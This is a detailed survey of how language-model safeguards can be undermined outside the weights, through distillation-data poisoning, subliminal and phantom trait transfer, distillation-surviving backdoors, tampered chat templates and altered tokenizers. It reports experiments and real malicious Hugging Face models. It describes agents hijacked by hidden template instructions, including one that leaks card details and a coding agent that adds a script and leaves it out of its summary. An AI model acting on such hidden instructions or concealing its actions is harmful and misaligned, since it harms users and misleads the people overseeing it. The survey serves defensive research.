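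Two studies from June 2026 examined what happens inside language models, which are far larger than these networks. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that a single steering vector accounts for most of the effect. A steering vector is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats moves the teacher's activity along such a direction, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a closely aligned direction.

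They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher, the numbers it generated no longer transmitted the trait, even though it was still instructed to love cats. The numbers did transmit the trait when they added the direction and removed the instruction. Undoing the change along the student's direction removed more than half of the behaviour.

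This account also explains why some traits fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that spread to students tended to be for animals whose direction could change the original model's preferences. Preferences for the four animals whose direction had no effect didn't spread at all. Different models represent the same idea along different directions, which would explain why the teacher and student need to share a base model.

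Refusal is a plausible candidate for transfer, because it also seems to have a direction of this kind. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to testing this. König, Kazmi and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B teachers by different amounts, trained students only on harmless data, and gave the models 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection. The transfer ratio, presumably the student's shift as a share of the teacher's, reached 0.61 for Qwen. For Llama it was 0.25 to 0.32, and transfer occurred only once the steering passed a threshold. The test is small, but among the studies of hidden traits this one bears most directly on safeguards.

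Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are much less alarmed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their tests on open-weight models, subliminal learning appeared only when they trained the student through a LoRA adapter, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training.

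The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at the best rank, up from 8.9% before training. When the test had no system prompt, the figure at the same rank was 12.9%. Another student, trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, reached 97.9%.

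"Artifact" seems too strong as a general description. LoRA doesn't appear in the theorem, and Kitkana and Arora's network had no adapter. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on low rank. But Nief and colleagues show that an attacker could hardly rely on this channel, because its strength varies with settings that the student's developer chooses. Accidental exposure is probably highest among hobbyists, who often train adapters because they can't afford to train all the weights.

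### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues introduced a different attack that does not require a shared base. They replaced number sequences with the ordinary questions and tasks in Alpaca, and told a teacher model to feel warmly about a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer concisely. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, or in which a language model found any trace of the sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers.

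Students trained on the poisoned data came to favour the subject even when they did not share a base model with the teacher. Answers from Gemma 3 had this effect on GPT-4.1, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The table shows the percentage of the time that two students trained on Gemma's answers named the subject when asked for a favourite. Students trained on clean data almost never named it. The informed judge was a language model that was told the subject and how the attack worked, and it removed anything suspicious. For paraphrasing, another model reworded every answer.

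| Student | Subject | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| | Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| | Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| | United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| | Ronald Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| | Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| | United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, which lowered the average from 58% to 51%, but paraphrasing lowered it to 36% and more than halved three of the four results for GPT-4.1 mini. Even after paraphrasing, most of the students had a preference they shouldn't have had. The judges and word-frequency checks flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as in clean data. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the pro-Stalin attack but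 none of the other three.

The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, which favors the attacker. In a smaller test, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A developer who mixes data from many sources would therefore weaken the attack, even without detecting it.

Nobody knows what in the data carries the sentiment. The attack survived after the informed judge removed overt answers, such as the talk of forging ahead that filled the pro-Stalin data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a follow-up post, addresses readers' suggestion that a few such answers caused the effect. Data from a teacher steered along a pro-subject direction worked much less well than data from an instructed teacher, even when the steered answers were openly enthusiastic, so Blank and colleagues' account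 doesn't seem to fit. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn common links between turns of phrase and subjects during their original training. If so, Phantom Transfer and subliminal learning are different phenomena, though both defeat the same filters.

The experiments are strong evidence about the limits of filtering but only indirect evidence about refusals, because they planted opinions and didn't test whether students complied with harmful requests.

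### Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

A backdoor gives a student much less to learn from than a love of owls does, because it affects the teacher only when the trigger appears rather than all the time. De Muri and colleagues took six Llama 2 models with backdoors from earlier research, all designed to make the model answer harmful requests, and distilled each into a clean Llama 2 using output probabilities. The triggers worked between 10.3% and 93.3% of the time on the teachers, but at most 5.7% of the time on the students. Five of the six backdoors worked less than 40% of the time even in the teacher, so there was little to pass on. The sixth is more convincing evidence, because its success rate fell from 93.3% to 2.0%.

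The researchers attribute this to rare triggers. Attackers choose unusual strings so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and those strings rarely appear in distillation prompts. De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive distillation, for an attacker who can guess what kind of prompts the developer will use. It worked on up to about 60% of harmful requests in the student, even though the distillation data was clean. Guessing the wrong dataset weakened the attack but often didn't stop it. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, or 20% after distillation on mathematics, so the backdoor doesn't account for all of the 60%.

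In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues used the same kind of trigger to compare distilling from a teacher's text with distilling from its probabilities. Their backdoor made the teachers refuse harmless requests at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. They distilled the teachers on number sequences and on Dolly, a public set of everyday prompts, and planted no trigger in either. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused.

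| Teacher | Student | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 4B | Gemma 4B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| | Gemma 2B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

The student learned a great deal of the triggered behavior when trained on the teacher's probabilities for everyday prompts, but almost none when trained on the teacher's text. This is presumably because parts of the trigger occur in those prompts and slightly shift the teacher's probabilities without changing the words it writes.

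In the same study, teachers trained on benchmark questions did pass that knowledge to students through text. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose by an average of 4.8 points after distillation on Dolly text and 3.2 points after distillation on numbers. The second figure needs caution because, in a check on the smallest student, numbers from a teacher that had never seen the benchmark also raised the score by 2.0 points. Numbers from the trained teacher raised it by 3.5 points, a difference of about three questions. The overall contrast with backdoors still makes sense, because broad knowledge changes a teacher's answers almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger appears.

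In both studies the student never saw the full trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?* (November 2026), Sumit, Rahman and colleagues examined what happens when the student does see it. They put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 distillation prompts, as an attacker might do by contributing to a public collection. The backdoored teachers, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, refused those prompts, and smaller models from the same families learned from the teachers.

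When the trigger came at the end of the request, the students refused at least 95% of the time. But Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher, on the same prompts with human answers and the fixed refusal, learned the backdoor nearly as well, so they had picked it up from the 150 examples. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. It refused 95% of the time after full distillation, 62% after training on the teacher's text alone and about 10% with no teacher.

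The students' backdoors also differed from their teachers'. The Llama teachers refused after 71% of wrong strings that were similar to the trigger, and their students after only 6%. When the trigger's position varied, Gemma students reacted to wrong strings more often than their teachers did. Someone who knows how a teacher's backdoor behaves could therefore misjudge the student's.

These results are consistent with Mansurov and colleagues' finding that text transmits almost no backdoor, because text transmits a backdoor well only when the prompts contain the trigger. Both studies measured unnecessary refusals, so only De Muri and colleagues' 60% figure concerns a lost safeguard.

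### Harmful examples that look like good ones

Developers who use large public datasets often keep only the examples with the highest quality scores. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this selection also protects a model's refusals. Selection helped with openly harmful examples, many of which scored badly. In one case, though, it discarded a larger share of the harmless examples than of the harmful ones, so the harmful share of the data rose.

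Examples that looked harmless but weakened refusals scored about as well as ordinary data, so filtering them out by score would also have removed much of the good data. Llama 2 became more willing to give harmful answers after training on just 100 of these high-scoring examples. Some of them changed the model's weights in much the same direction as openly harmful examples did, especially in the lower and middle layers.

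Li and colleagues then wrote examples designed to score well on quality and make models trained on them harmful. When selection discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90% of the examples developed from harmful material. The resulting models averaged between 3.30 and 4.01 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Quality scores are not designed to judge safety, and many developers also run a separate safety filter, which might catch some of these examples. Those developed from ordinary Dolly entries would be harder to catch because they contain nothing openly harmful.

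### Defences when filtering fails

The most useful fact about a dataset is which teacher model wrote it. A developer who knows that the teacher and student have different base models can largely discount subliminal learning, though not Phantom Transfer. The developer can also test the teacher for missing refusals before using its answers. Both steps require an accurate record of the dataset's origin, which many shared datasets lack. Generating new answers from a trusted teacher avoids this problem but requires running the teacher.

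If the teacher model's origin is doubtful, distilling on its text looks safer than distilling on its probabilities. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests on Dolly, using text cut the backdoor's average success rate from 57.5% to 1.1%, and the student models gained exactly as much on GPQA. This precaution is easy to take, but it doesn't help if someone has planted the trigger in the prompts.

Paraphrasing is less dependable. It had mixed results in *Phantom Transfer*, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrases. Replacing the teacher's text with scores may not help either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained only on their own answers still acquired a hidden trait through the scores that a judge model gave those answers.

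Some defences change the training. Liminal training penalises a student for drifting from its original output probabilities, most strongly early in training, and earlier work found that it suppressed subliminal learning in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network it only delayed the effect, and the student still reached 49.0% accuracy. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, which finds and blocks a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. The researchers tested it on one model with rank-8 adapters. STIFLE assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, which a backdoored teacher doesn't do, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

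The remaining option is to test the student model. Testing should catch faults that are always present, because a student that has lost its refusals will answer harmful requests even if no one can find the cause in the data. The tests should cover more than the suspected trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together.

Distillation can reveal a quirk that the teacher model conceals. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) distilled models that concealed a quirk, and the students described it in detail when asked. For some quirks, these descriptions became common early in training and then declined, perhaps because the student learned the quirk before it learned to hide it. Testing only the finished student could therefore miss the quirk.

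Backdoors are harder to find by questioning a model directly. When Draganov and colleagues tried this on their poisoned models, a judge suspected a problem in every case, compared with 30% for a clean model. The method did much worse on versions whose bias appeared only after a trigger. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, trying possible triggers in several positions, and training a comparison student without the teacher to learn whether the fault lies in the teacher or the prompts. This advice is sound for an organisation that already suspects a particular trigger, but otherwise the tester has to guess which triggers to try.

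### Whether anyone has found a poisoned dataset

There appears to be no public case of a model trained on a distillation dataset that someone had poisoned with hostile intent. The closest is an anonymous blog post, theguptalog's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* (2026), which describes uploading 1,050 code examples, 50 of them designed to teach a model to write insecure code, to test whether anyone was checking. The blogger says the dataset was downloaded 2,400 times in six months and that Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of a report. Nobody has confirmed the story, the original page is gone, and the blogger knows of no model trained on the data.

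Confirmed malicious datasets have attacked computers rather than model safeguards. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* cites a survey of more than 176,000 datasets that found nine with malicious loading scripts. The security company Elastic describes a July 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's processing system through a dataset's configuration.

*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search of every public dataset on the hub that found 221,303 working passwords and access keys, so large-scale scanning is possible. A scanner can recognise a key by its format and check whether it works, but poisoned answers have no such format. The judge in *Phantom Transfer* missed most of them even when told what to look for.

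## Chat templates

A chat template changes only the text that a model reads, not its weights, so none of the methods in the previous sections for inspecting and repairing weights would detect or remove a malicious template.

### How a template builds the model's input

According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates*, even a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. The template has to produce that sequence in the format the model learned during fine-tuning.

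Suppose a library runs an assistant with the instruction "Answer in one sentence", and a visitor asks when the library opens. The runtime stores these as two messages, one labelled "system" and the other "user". A typical template writes a marker that opens a turn, then the word "system", the instruction and a closing marker. It does the same for the visitor's question with the word "user". Then it opens a third turn, writes "assistant" and stops. The model continues the text, and the visitor sees the continuation as the answer.

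For a single question without a system message, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the result as

x = b r₁ m e b r₂

where b and e are the markers that open and close a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the names of the user and the assistant, and m is the user's message. Only m comes from the user. The template supplies the rest, and it can add anything else its author wants.

Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Templates need these features to handle tools, images and optional reasoning, so a legitimate template can be hundreds of lines long.

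Now suppose someone has edited the library's template so that it also inserts a system turn recommending a particular bookshop. The visitor never sees this turn. The model can't distinguish it from the library's instruction, because both arrive between the same markers. The model has also been trained to treat system text as authoritative.

A filter on user input doesn't help, because it checks the question before the runtime applies the template. Fogel (2025), who first described this attack publicly in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, points out that security products rarely monitor what happens between the runtime and the model. A filter on the model's answers might catch an openly harmful one, but probably not a bookshop recommendation or a plausible mistake.

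### Refusals lost to the wrong format

Jiang and colleagues sent several models 520 harmful instructions in different formats to measure how much the wrong format weakens refusals. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged harmful when the instructions used each model's own template, OpenAI's ChatML format, or no markers.

| Model | Own template | ChatML | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|
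| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 9.0 | 55.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 50.0 |

Removing the turn markers made every model less safe. One likely reason is that these models learned to refuse from examples that contained turn markers, and text without them looks less like those examples. Switching to a different template had a large effect only on Vicuna, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers with ChatML than with its own format.

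*ChatBug* treats the mismatch as an attack by a user who controls the format. Someone who converts a model and leaves out its template could cause the same loss of safeguards by accident. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Jiang and colleagues largely fixed the problem with further training, but the repaired model was noticeably less useful.

### A backdoor without any change to the weights

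Fogel and a team from Pillar Security and Fujitsu then tested deliberate tampering on a much larger scale. In their scenario, the attacker takes a GGUF file, edits its template and publishes the copy. The edited template checks the user's latest message for a trigger. If it finds the trigger, it adds a hidden instruction before the operator's system text. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template.

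A template backdoor changes the model's input only when the trigger is present, so it can't fire without the trigger or harm the model's ordinary performance. The backdoors in adapters often reduced accuracy somewhat or fired at the wrong time. Attackers also don't need to train anything for a template backdoor, but they do need a trigger that victims will type. Fogel and colleagues chose everyday phrases that the intended victims might well use unprompted.

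The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with between one billion and 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and 14.8% when the trigger activated the backdoor in the edited template. With either the trigger or the edited template alone, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model's answer gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

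In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, models did so 90% of the time when told to show the address openly, 81% when told to hide it in a comment and 67% when told to encode it. No model produced the address without the trigger. The table gives results for some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, backdoor active | Address included openly |
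|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8 | 19.2 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 7.2 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4 | 17.2 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0 | 67.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.8 | 2.6 | 88 |
| Mistral 8B | 88.4 | 29.2 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 4.6 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8 | 4.4 | 100 |

In the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, accuracy under the backdoor fell steadily as models got larger. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including hidden ones. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and Qwen3 4B only partly fits this explanation, because it always included the address but kept most of its accuracy when told to give wrong answers.

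The choice of runtime hardly mattered. The team repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the backdoor active was between 2.0% and 9.8% in every case. This is expected because all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

Neither experiment measured refusals. Fogel and colleagues argue that their results carry over to any hidden instruction, because the template delivers all of them in the same way. But whether the model obeys also depends on the instruction's content. Llama 3.1 8B included the address openly 85% of the time but never produced the encoded version. Developers also train models to refuse some requests regardless of the system text, so a hidden instruction to drop all refusals might work much less often than one to misstate a date.

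### Hijacked agents

The same attack is more serious when the model works as an agent, because an agent can act on a hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes on two standard tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, in which an agent does a task for a user while an attacker tries to divert it.

On AgentDojo, which covers banking, office work, messaging and travel, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of episodes with Mistral 8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS 20B and 19.2% with Qwen3 8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, the backdoor raised the rate from 1.7% to 83.0% for Mistral. The increases were smaller for GPT-OSS, from 17.2% to 33.5%, and for Qwen3, from 6.2% to 15.8%.

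Qwen3 8B writes out long reasoning before it acts. In the AgentDojo attacks that failed, it overlooked the hidden instruction about 46% of the time, ran out of room to reason in another 28% of cases, and got the attacker's account number wrong in 15%. It rarely refused. Fogel and colleagues conclude that its lower attack success rate isn't a safety property. They gave the other two models a more ready-made instruction, and they expect that a similar one for Qwen3 8B would close much of the gap. Because the attacks weren't quite the same, the comparison between the three models is less informative than it looks.

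The tests include defences against prompt injection that separate the user's task from text the agent reads, such as emails and web pages. On AgentDojo, the defence made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction was in the system text, not in an email. On Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task. The other two left the rate at 78.7% and 82.0%. These defences are safeguards in the sense of rules placed around a model, so the results are the study's most direct evidence that a template can defeat a safeguard.

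Two smaller demonstrations used popular, unmodified agent software. A shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase normally. A programming agent added the researchers' script to a web application when the developer's request contained the trigger, and didn't mention the script in its summary.

### Templates that strengthen refusals

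Fogel and colleagues also used templates to protect a model against its users. Their defensive template removes any text in the user's message that imitates turn markers, and labels the rest as untrusted. They tested the template with and without a safety-focused system prompt on one model from each family. The table shows the percentage of 100 jailbreak prompts that each model refused.

| Model | No addition | System prompt | Template | Both |
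|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 29 | 39 | 29 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84 | 87 | 93 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 | 47 | 53 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 73 | 70 | 63 |
| Phi-3.1 mini | 63 | 71 | 73 | 79 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72 | 73 | 84 | 88 |
| Average | 61 | 67 | 69 | 73 |

The template alone raised the average refusal rate by about eight points, and the two measures together raised it by about twelve. The template alone did not raise Mistral's refusal rate, and Llama refused less often with both measures than with either one alone. With only 100 prompts per model, differences of a few points could be chance, but the rise in the averages is too large to be.

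The models refused at most 1% of a set of harmless questions. These were simple factual questions with nothing in them to trigger a refusal, so the test gives little evidence of how often the models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

In the only experiment in the study that measured refusals, the defensive template moderately raised the refusal rate. A template could probably also lower the rate, but it is not known by how much. Anyone who repackages the model can remove the defence by replacing the template.

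### What early surveys found

Pillar Security reported the weakness in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a popular program for running models. Hugging Face replied that the issue was how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Test files that the researchers uploaded had passed Hugging Face's security scans. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026), a February summary of the research, still described the number of tampered templates in circulation as an open question.

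Several people searched the hub around that time, though not all for the same thing. An early survey, listed on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, checked more than 116,000 GGUF models for templates that run code on the user's computer. Templates could do this because one Python library for GGUF files used to run them without restrictions. Its developers fixed the flaw in May 2024, and JFrog notes that later versions aren't affected. The survey found one dangerous model, which a security researcher had made as a demonstration. The survey would not have caught a template that only adds text.

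In January 2026, Hodgkinson looked for poisoned templates for the software company Splunk, in *Trust at Inference Time*. Hugging Face then listed 156,838 GGUF models. Hodgkinson extracted the templates by downloading only the beginning of each file, then removed duplicates and reduced the collection to about 50 templates, few enough for a person to read. A template counted as concerning if it differed substantially from the one on the model's page, especially if it added instructions that the page didn't disclose. All the differences Hodgkinson found had ordinary explanations, such as an uploader adapting a model to a different runtime. Hodgkinson called template poisoning "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

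*Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of 185,000 models, flagged 24 templates. Twenty contained code meant to run on the user's computer. The other four changed the model's answers under certain conditions, and one of these told the model to insert a link and not mention its instructions. The audit claims no false positives but describes its findings as indicators of risk, not verdicts. At least one of the four was in a repository with "test" in its name, so some or all of the four may have been experiments. If the audit is accurate, poisoned templates were on the hub before anyone reported an attack, but it does not show that they reached a victim.

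### Five malicious models in November 2026

The first public report of real attacks came on 27 November 2026. Düzgün, who published it through the security project Malspark, had scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face the day before and found five that contained malicious GGUF files. The files came from two accounts, which Düzgün treats as separate actors.

One account uploaded two models with a Windows trojan stored in the part of the file that runtimes ignore. The chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would start the trojan. The trojan could steal passwords, record the screen and mine cryptocurrency. The same account had created twelve empty repositories, several named after models people were expecting, which suggests its owner planned to publish more.

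The other account uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at security workers. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody outside the operation knows what it did. The design closely resembles the triggered templates that Fogel and colleagues had tested on agents.

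KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German trade report, criticises Düzgün's headline for describing the 2,428 downloads by 27 November as "2400+ Victims". The number of infected computers is unknown.

The number of people affected was probably much smaller than the number of downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that loading any of the five files did nothing by itself. With the two trojan models, the user had to run a strange command that the model printed for no apparent reason. With the other three, the user needed an agent with permission to run commands, and the small model had to follow the false instruction correctly.

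Timing reduces the number further. The two trojan models, which account for 1,946 of the downloads, went online on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. Their uploader switched to the malicious templates only on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded either model before then received the trojan but not the template that would have prompted them to start it.

Düzgün described all five models as still online on Hugging Face on 27 November. Faisal reported a day later that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy. His article puts the download count at 2,807 by then, but its headline gives 2,428 as the number before the takedown. KIberblick confirmed on 29 November that all five were disabled. It also found a copy of one model, with 173 downloads, still available in Ollama's own model library.

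Like most malware campaigns on the hub, these attacks targeted computers. There is no sign that the attackers wanted to weaken models' refusals, and they would have had little reason to, because they advertised all five models as uncensored or something similar.

The label may also have helped the attackers, because uncensored versions usually come from individuals rather than the original developer, and people who want one are used to trusting strangers. A model without refusals may also be more likely to print a suspicious command, though nobody seems to have tested whether that made a difference here.

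The attacks still matter for safeguards because they show that people outside research use templates to give models instructions without users noticing. A template that told the model to comply with harmful requests would reach users in the same way.

### Why the surveys count templates so differently

Published counts of chat templates on Hugging Face range from 24 to more than half a million, mostly because the surveys counted different things.

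| Source | Date | Models covered | Templates | Malicious or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF | About 50 after grouping, including 24 main chat templates | 0 |
| Fogel and colleagues | April 2026 | About 180,000 GGUF | 3,130 distinct | Did not search |
| *Canary* | Undated | 185,000 GGUF | More than 130,000 | 24 |
| Düzgün | November 2026 | 3.27 million of all types | 572,184 | 5 |

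Düzgün scanned 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup. These weren't only from GGUF files, since models in other formats carry their templates in a separate file. The total evidently includes many copies of the same few texts, and *Canary* likewise seems to count every template it read.

Fogel and colleagues counted only distinct templates. Fogel puts the number at around 2,600 in January 2026, the month of Hodgkinson's survey, so growth can't explain why one count is in the thousands and the other is 24. Neither source explains when it treats two templates as the same. Most likely, Fogel and colleagues counted every variation in the text as a separate template, while Hodgkinson grouped templates that differed only in style or structure.

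Chat templates often vary slightly, even within official releases. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a model family that comes in four sizes. The two smaller models share one template, and the two larger models share another that adds four tokens before the answer when reasoning is switched off. These count as two templates if any difference in text matters, but might count as one if templates are grouped by purpose.

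The surveys may also have covered different numbers of files. Hodgkinson mentions metadata from roughly 156,000 files, or about one per model, while Fogel and colleagues found about ten GGUF files per repository. A repository often holds several quantized versions of a model, each with its own copy of the template. If Hodgkinson read only one file per repository, the survey would have missed a malicious template in any of the other files.

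Grouping similar templates is a sensible way to learn what the hub contains, but it could miss an attack. The backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built added fewer than ten lines to the original template, so a loose grouping rule could have put a backdoored template in the same group as the clean one. Hodgkinson's result is therefore good evidence that tampering wasn't widespread in January, but weaker evidence that there was none.

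The five malicious models don't conflict with Düzgün's result, because they went online between 21 and 24 November, after Düzgün's scan. The scan covered only the models online on a single day, so it can't show whether anyone uploaded and removed similar models between then and November.

A template that weakens refusals might be harder to find than these five were, because it would need only an instruction to answer everything, with no download command or hidden program. That instruction could be a legitimate feature of a model advertised as uncensored, so a scanner would need the uploader's description of the model to classify the template as malicious.

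## Tokenizers and configuration files

After the chat template assembles the conversation, the tokenizer converts the text to numbers for the model, then converts the model's output from numbers back to text. Someone who alters the tokenizer can therefore change the model's input, or what the user sees, without changing the weights.

### Encoding and decoding

Suppose a model controls a heating system and has a tokenizer with only four entries.

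| Number | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | turn |
| 2 | heating |
| 3 | on |
| 4 | off |

Encoding converts text to numbers, so the request "turn heating on" becomes 1, 2, 3. Decoding converts numbers back to text, so if the model outputs 1, 2, 3, the thermostat receives "turn heating on".

Now suppose someone has changed the text of entry 3 to "off". Given the same input numbers, the model still outputs 1, 2, 3, but the thermostat receives "turn heating off". Tests of the weights would find nothing wrong, because the error arises after the model has finished. A change to encoding causes an error before the model starts. If the tokenizer converts the word "on" to 4, the model receives a request to turn the heating off and processes it correctly, though the user asked for the heating to be turned on.

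A language model's tokenizer has tens of thousands of entries or more. Most are words and fragments of words, and a few are reserved for markers such as those that separate turns. The same text can usually be split in several ways. With entries for "heating", "heat" and "ing", for example, the tokenizer could encode "heating" as one token or two. Its rules always produce the same split, so the model is trained almost entirely on that one. On Hugging Face, the entries and rules are in a plain text file next to the weights, and another file there often contains the chat template.

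### Demonstrations of tokenizer tampering

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes how to plant a backdoor by altering a tokenizer's dictionary, without any training. The tests covered nine models and three tasks (sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and translation), none of which involves refusals.

*Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a 2024 warning from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, covers attacks on encoding and decoding. The attacker needs write access to the model's repository or to the copy stored on the user's machine. An attacker with that access to a company's server could do a lot of other damage, but anyone who republishes a model on a hub has full control of their own copy.

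The red team considered tokenizers attractive targets because the file, unlike weights, is easy to read and edit, and because hundreds of derivative models may share one tokenizer. It recommended auditing tokenizers, tracking their versions, and checking the file at runtime, since checking only the stored file would miss later changes. It also recommended logging token IDs as well as text, because text alone may not reveal where an error came from.

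*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, May 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated decoding attacks on agents. Altered vocabulary entries redirected web addresses, replaced one command with another, and added an unrequested tool call. The attack works on models in the safetensors and GGUF formats and in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. It also persists through fine-tuning, which normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged. A merge can pass on a bad tokenizer too, because its recipe may take the tokenizer from a single source model.

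Divyanshu gives no success rate and reports no case of anyone using the attack. The replacement should work every time the model produces the altered token, so it would be more useful to measure how soon users notice. An altered entry affects every sentence in which its token appears, and in the command demonstration the model's reply mentioned the substituted command. An attacker would therefore need a token that is common enough to matter but rarely shown to the user.

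Divyanshu lists classification labels among the outputs that tampering can change. Changed labels are the clearest danger to safeguards, because some operators use a second model to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. If that model's tokenizer turned "unsafe" into "safe", the filter would let harmful text through even though the model had classified it correctly.

### Whether an altered tokenizer can remove refusals

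Changing how a tokenizer decodes a model's output can't make the model comply with a harmful request. If the model has generated a refusal, its output token IDs contain no harmful answer to decode. Changing how the tokenizer encodes the request could have more effect, because a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it. Divyanshu mentions that others have modified tokenizers to change refusals, but gives no results from that work.

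The best measurements are of a related attack, in which the attacker leaves the tokenizer alone and chooses how to split the request into tokens, without changing any of its characters. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested an existing method of searching for splits that make a model less likely to refuse. The attack succeeded 40% of the time on OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model.

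Models usually understand oddly split text because their early layers put the fragments back together. Refusals appear to be more fragile. Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and found that the attack made the refusal signal harder to detect. The attack weakened the signal for the request's topic no more than random splits did. When the researchers added the refusal direction back, the model refused again.

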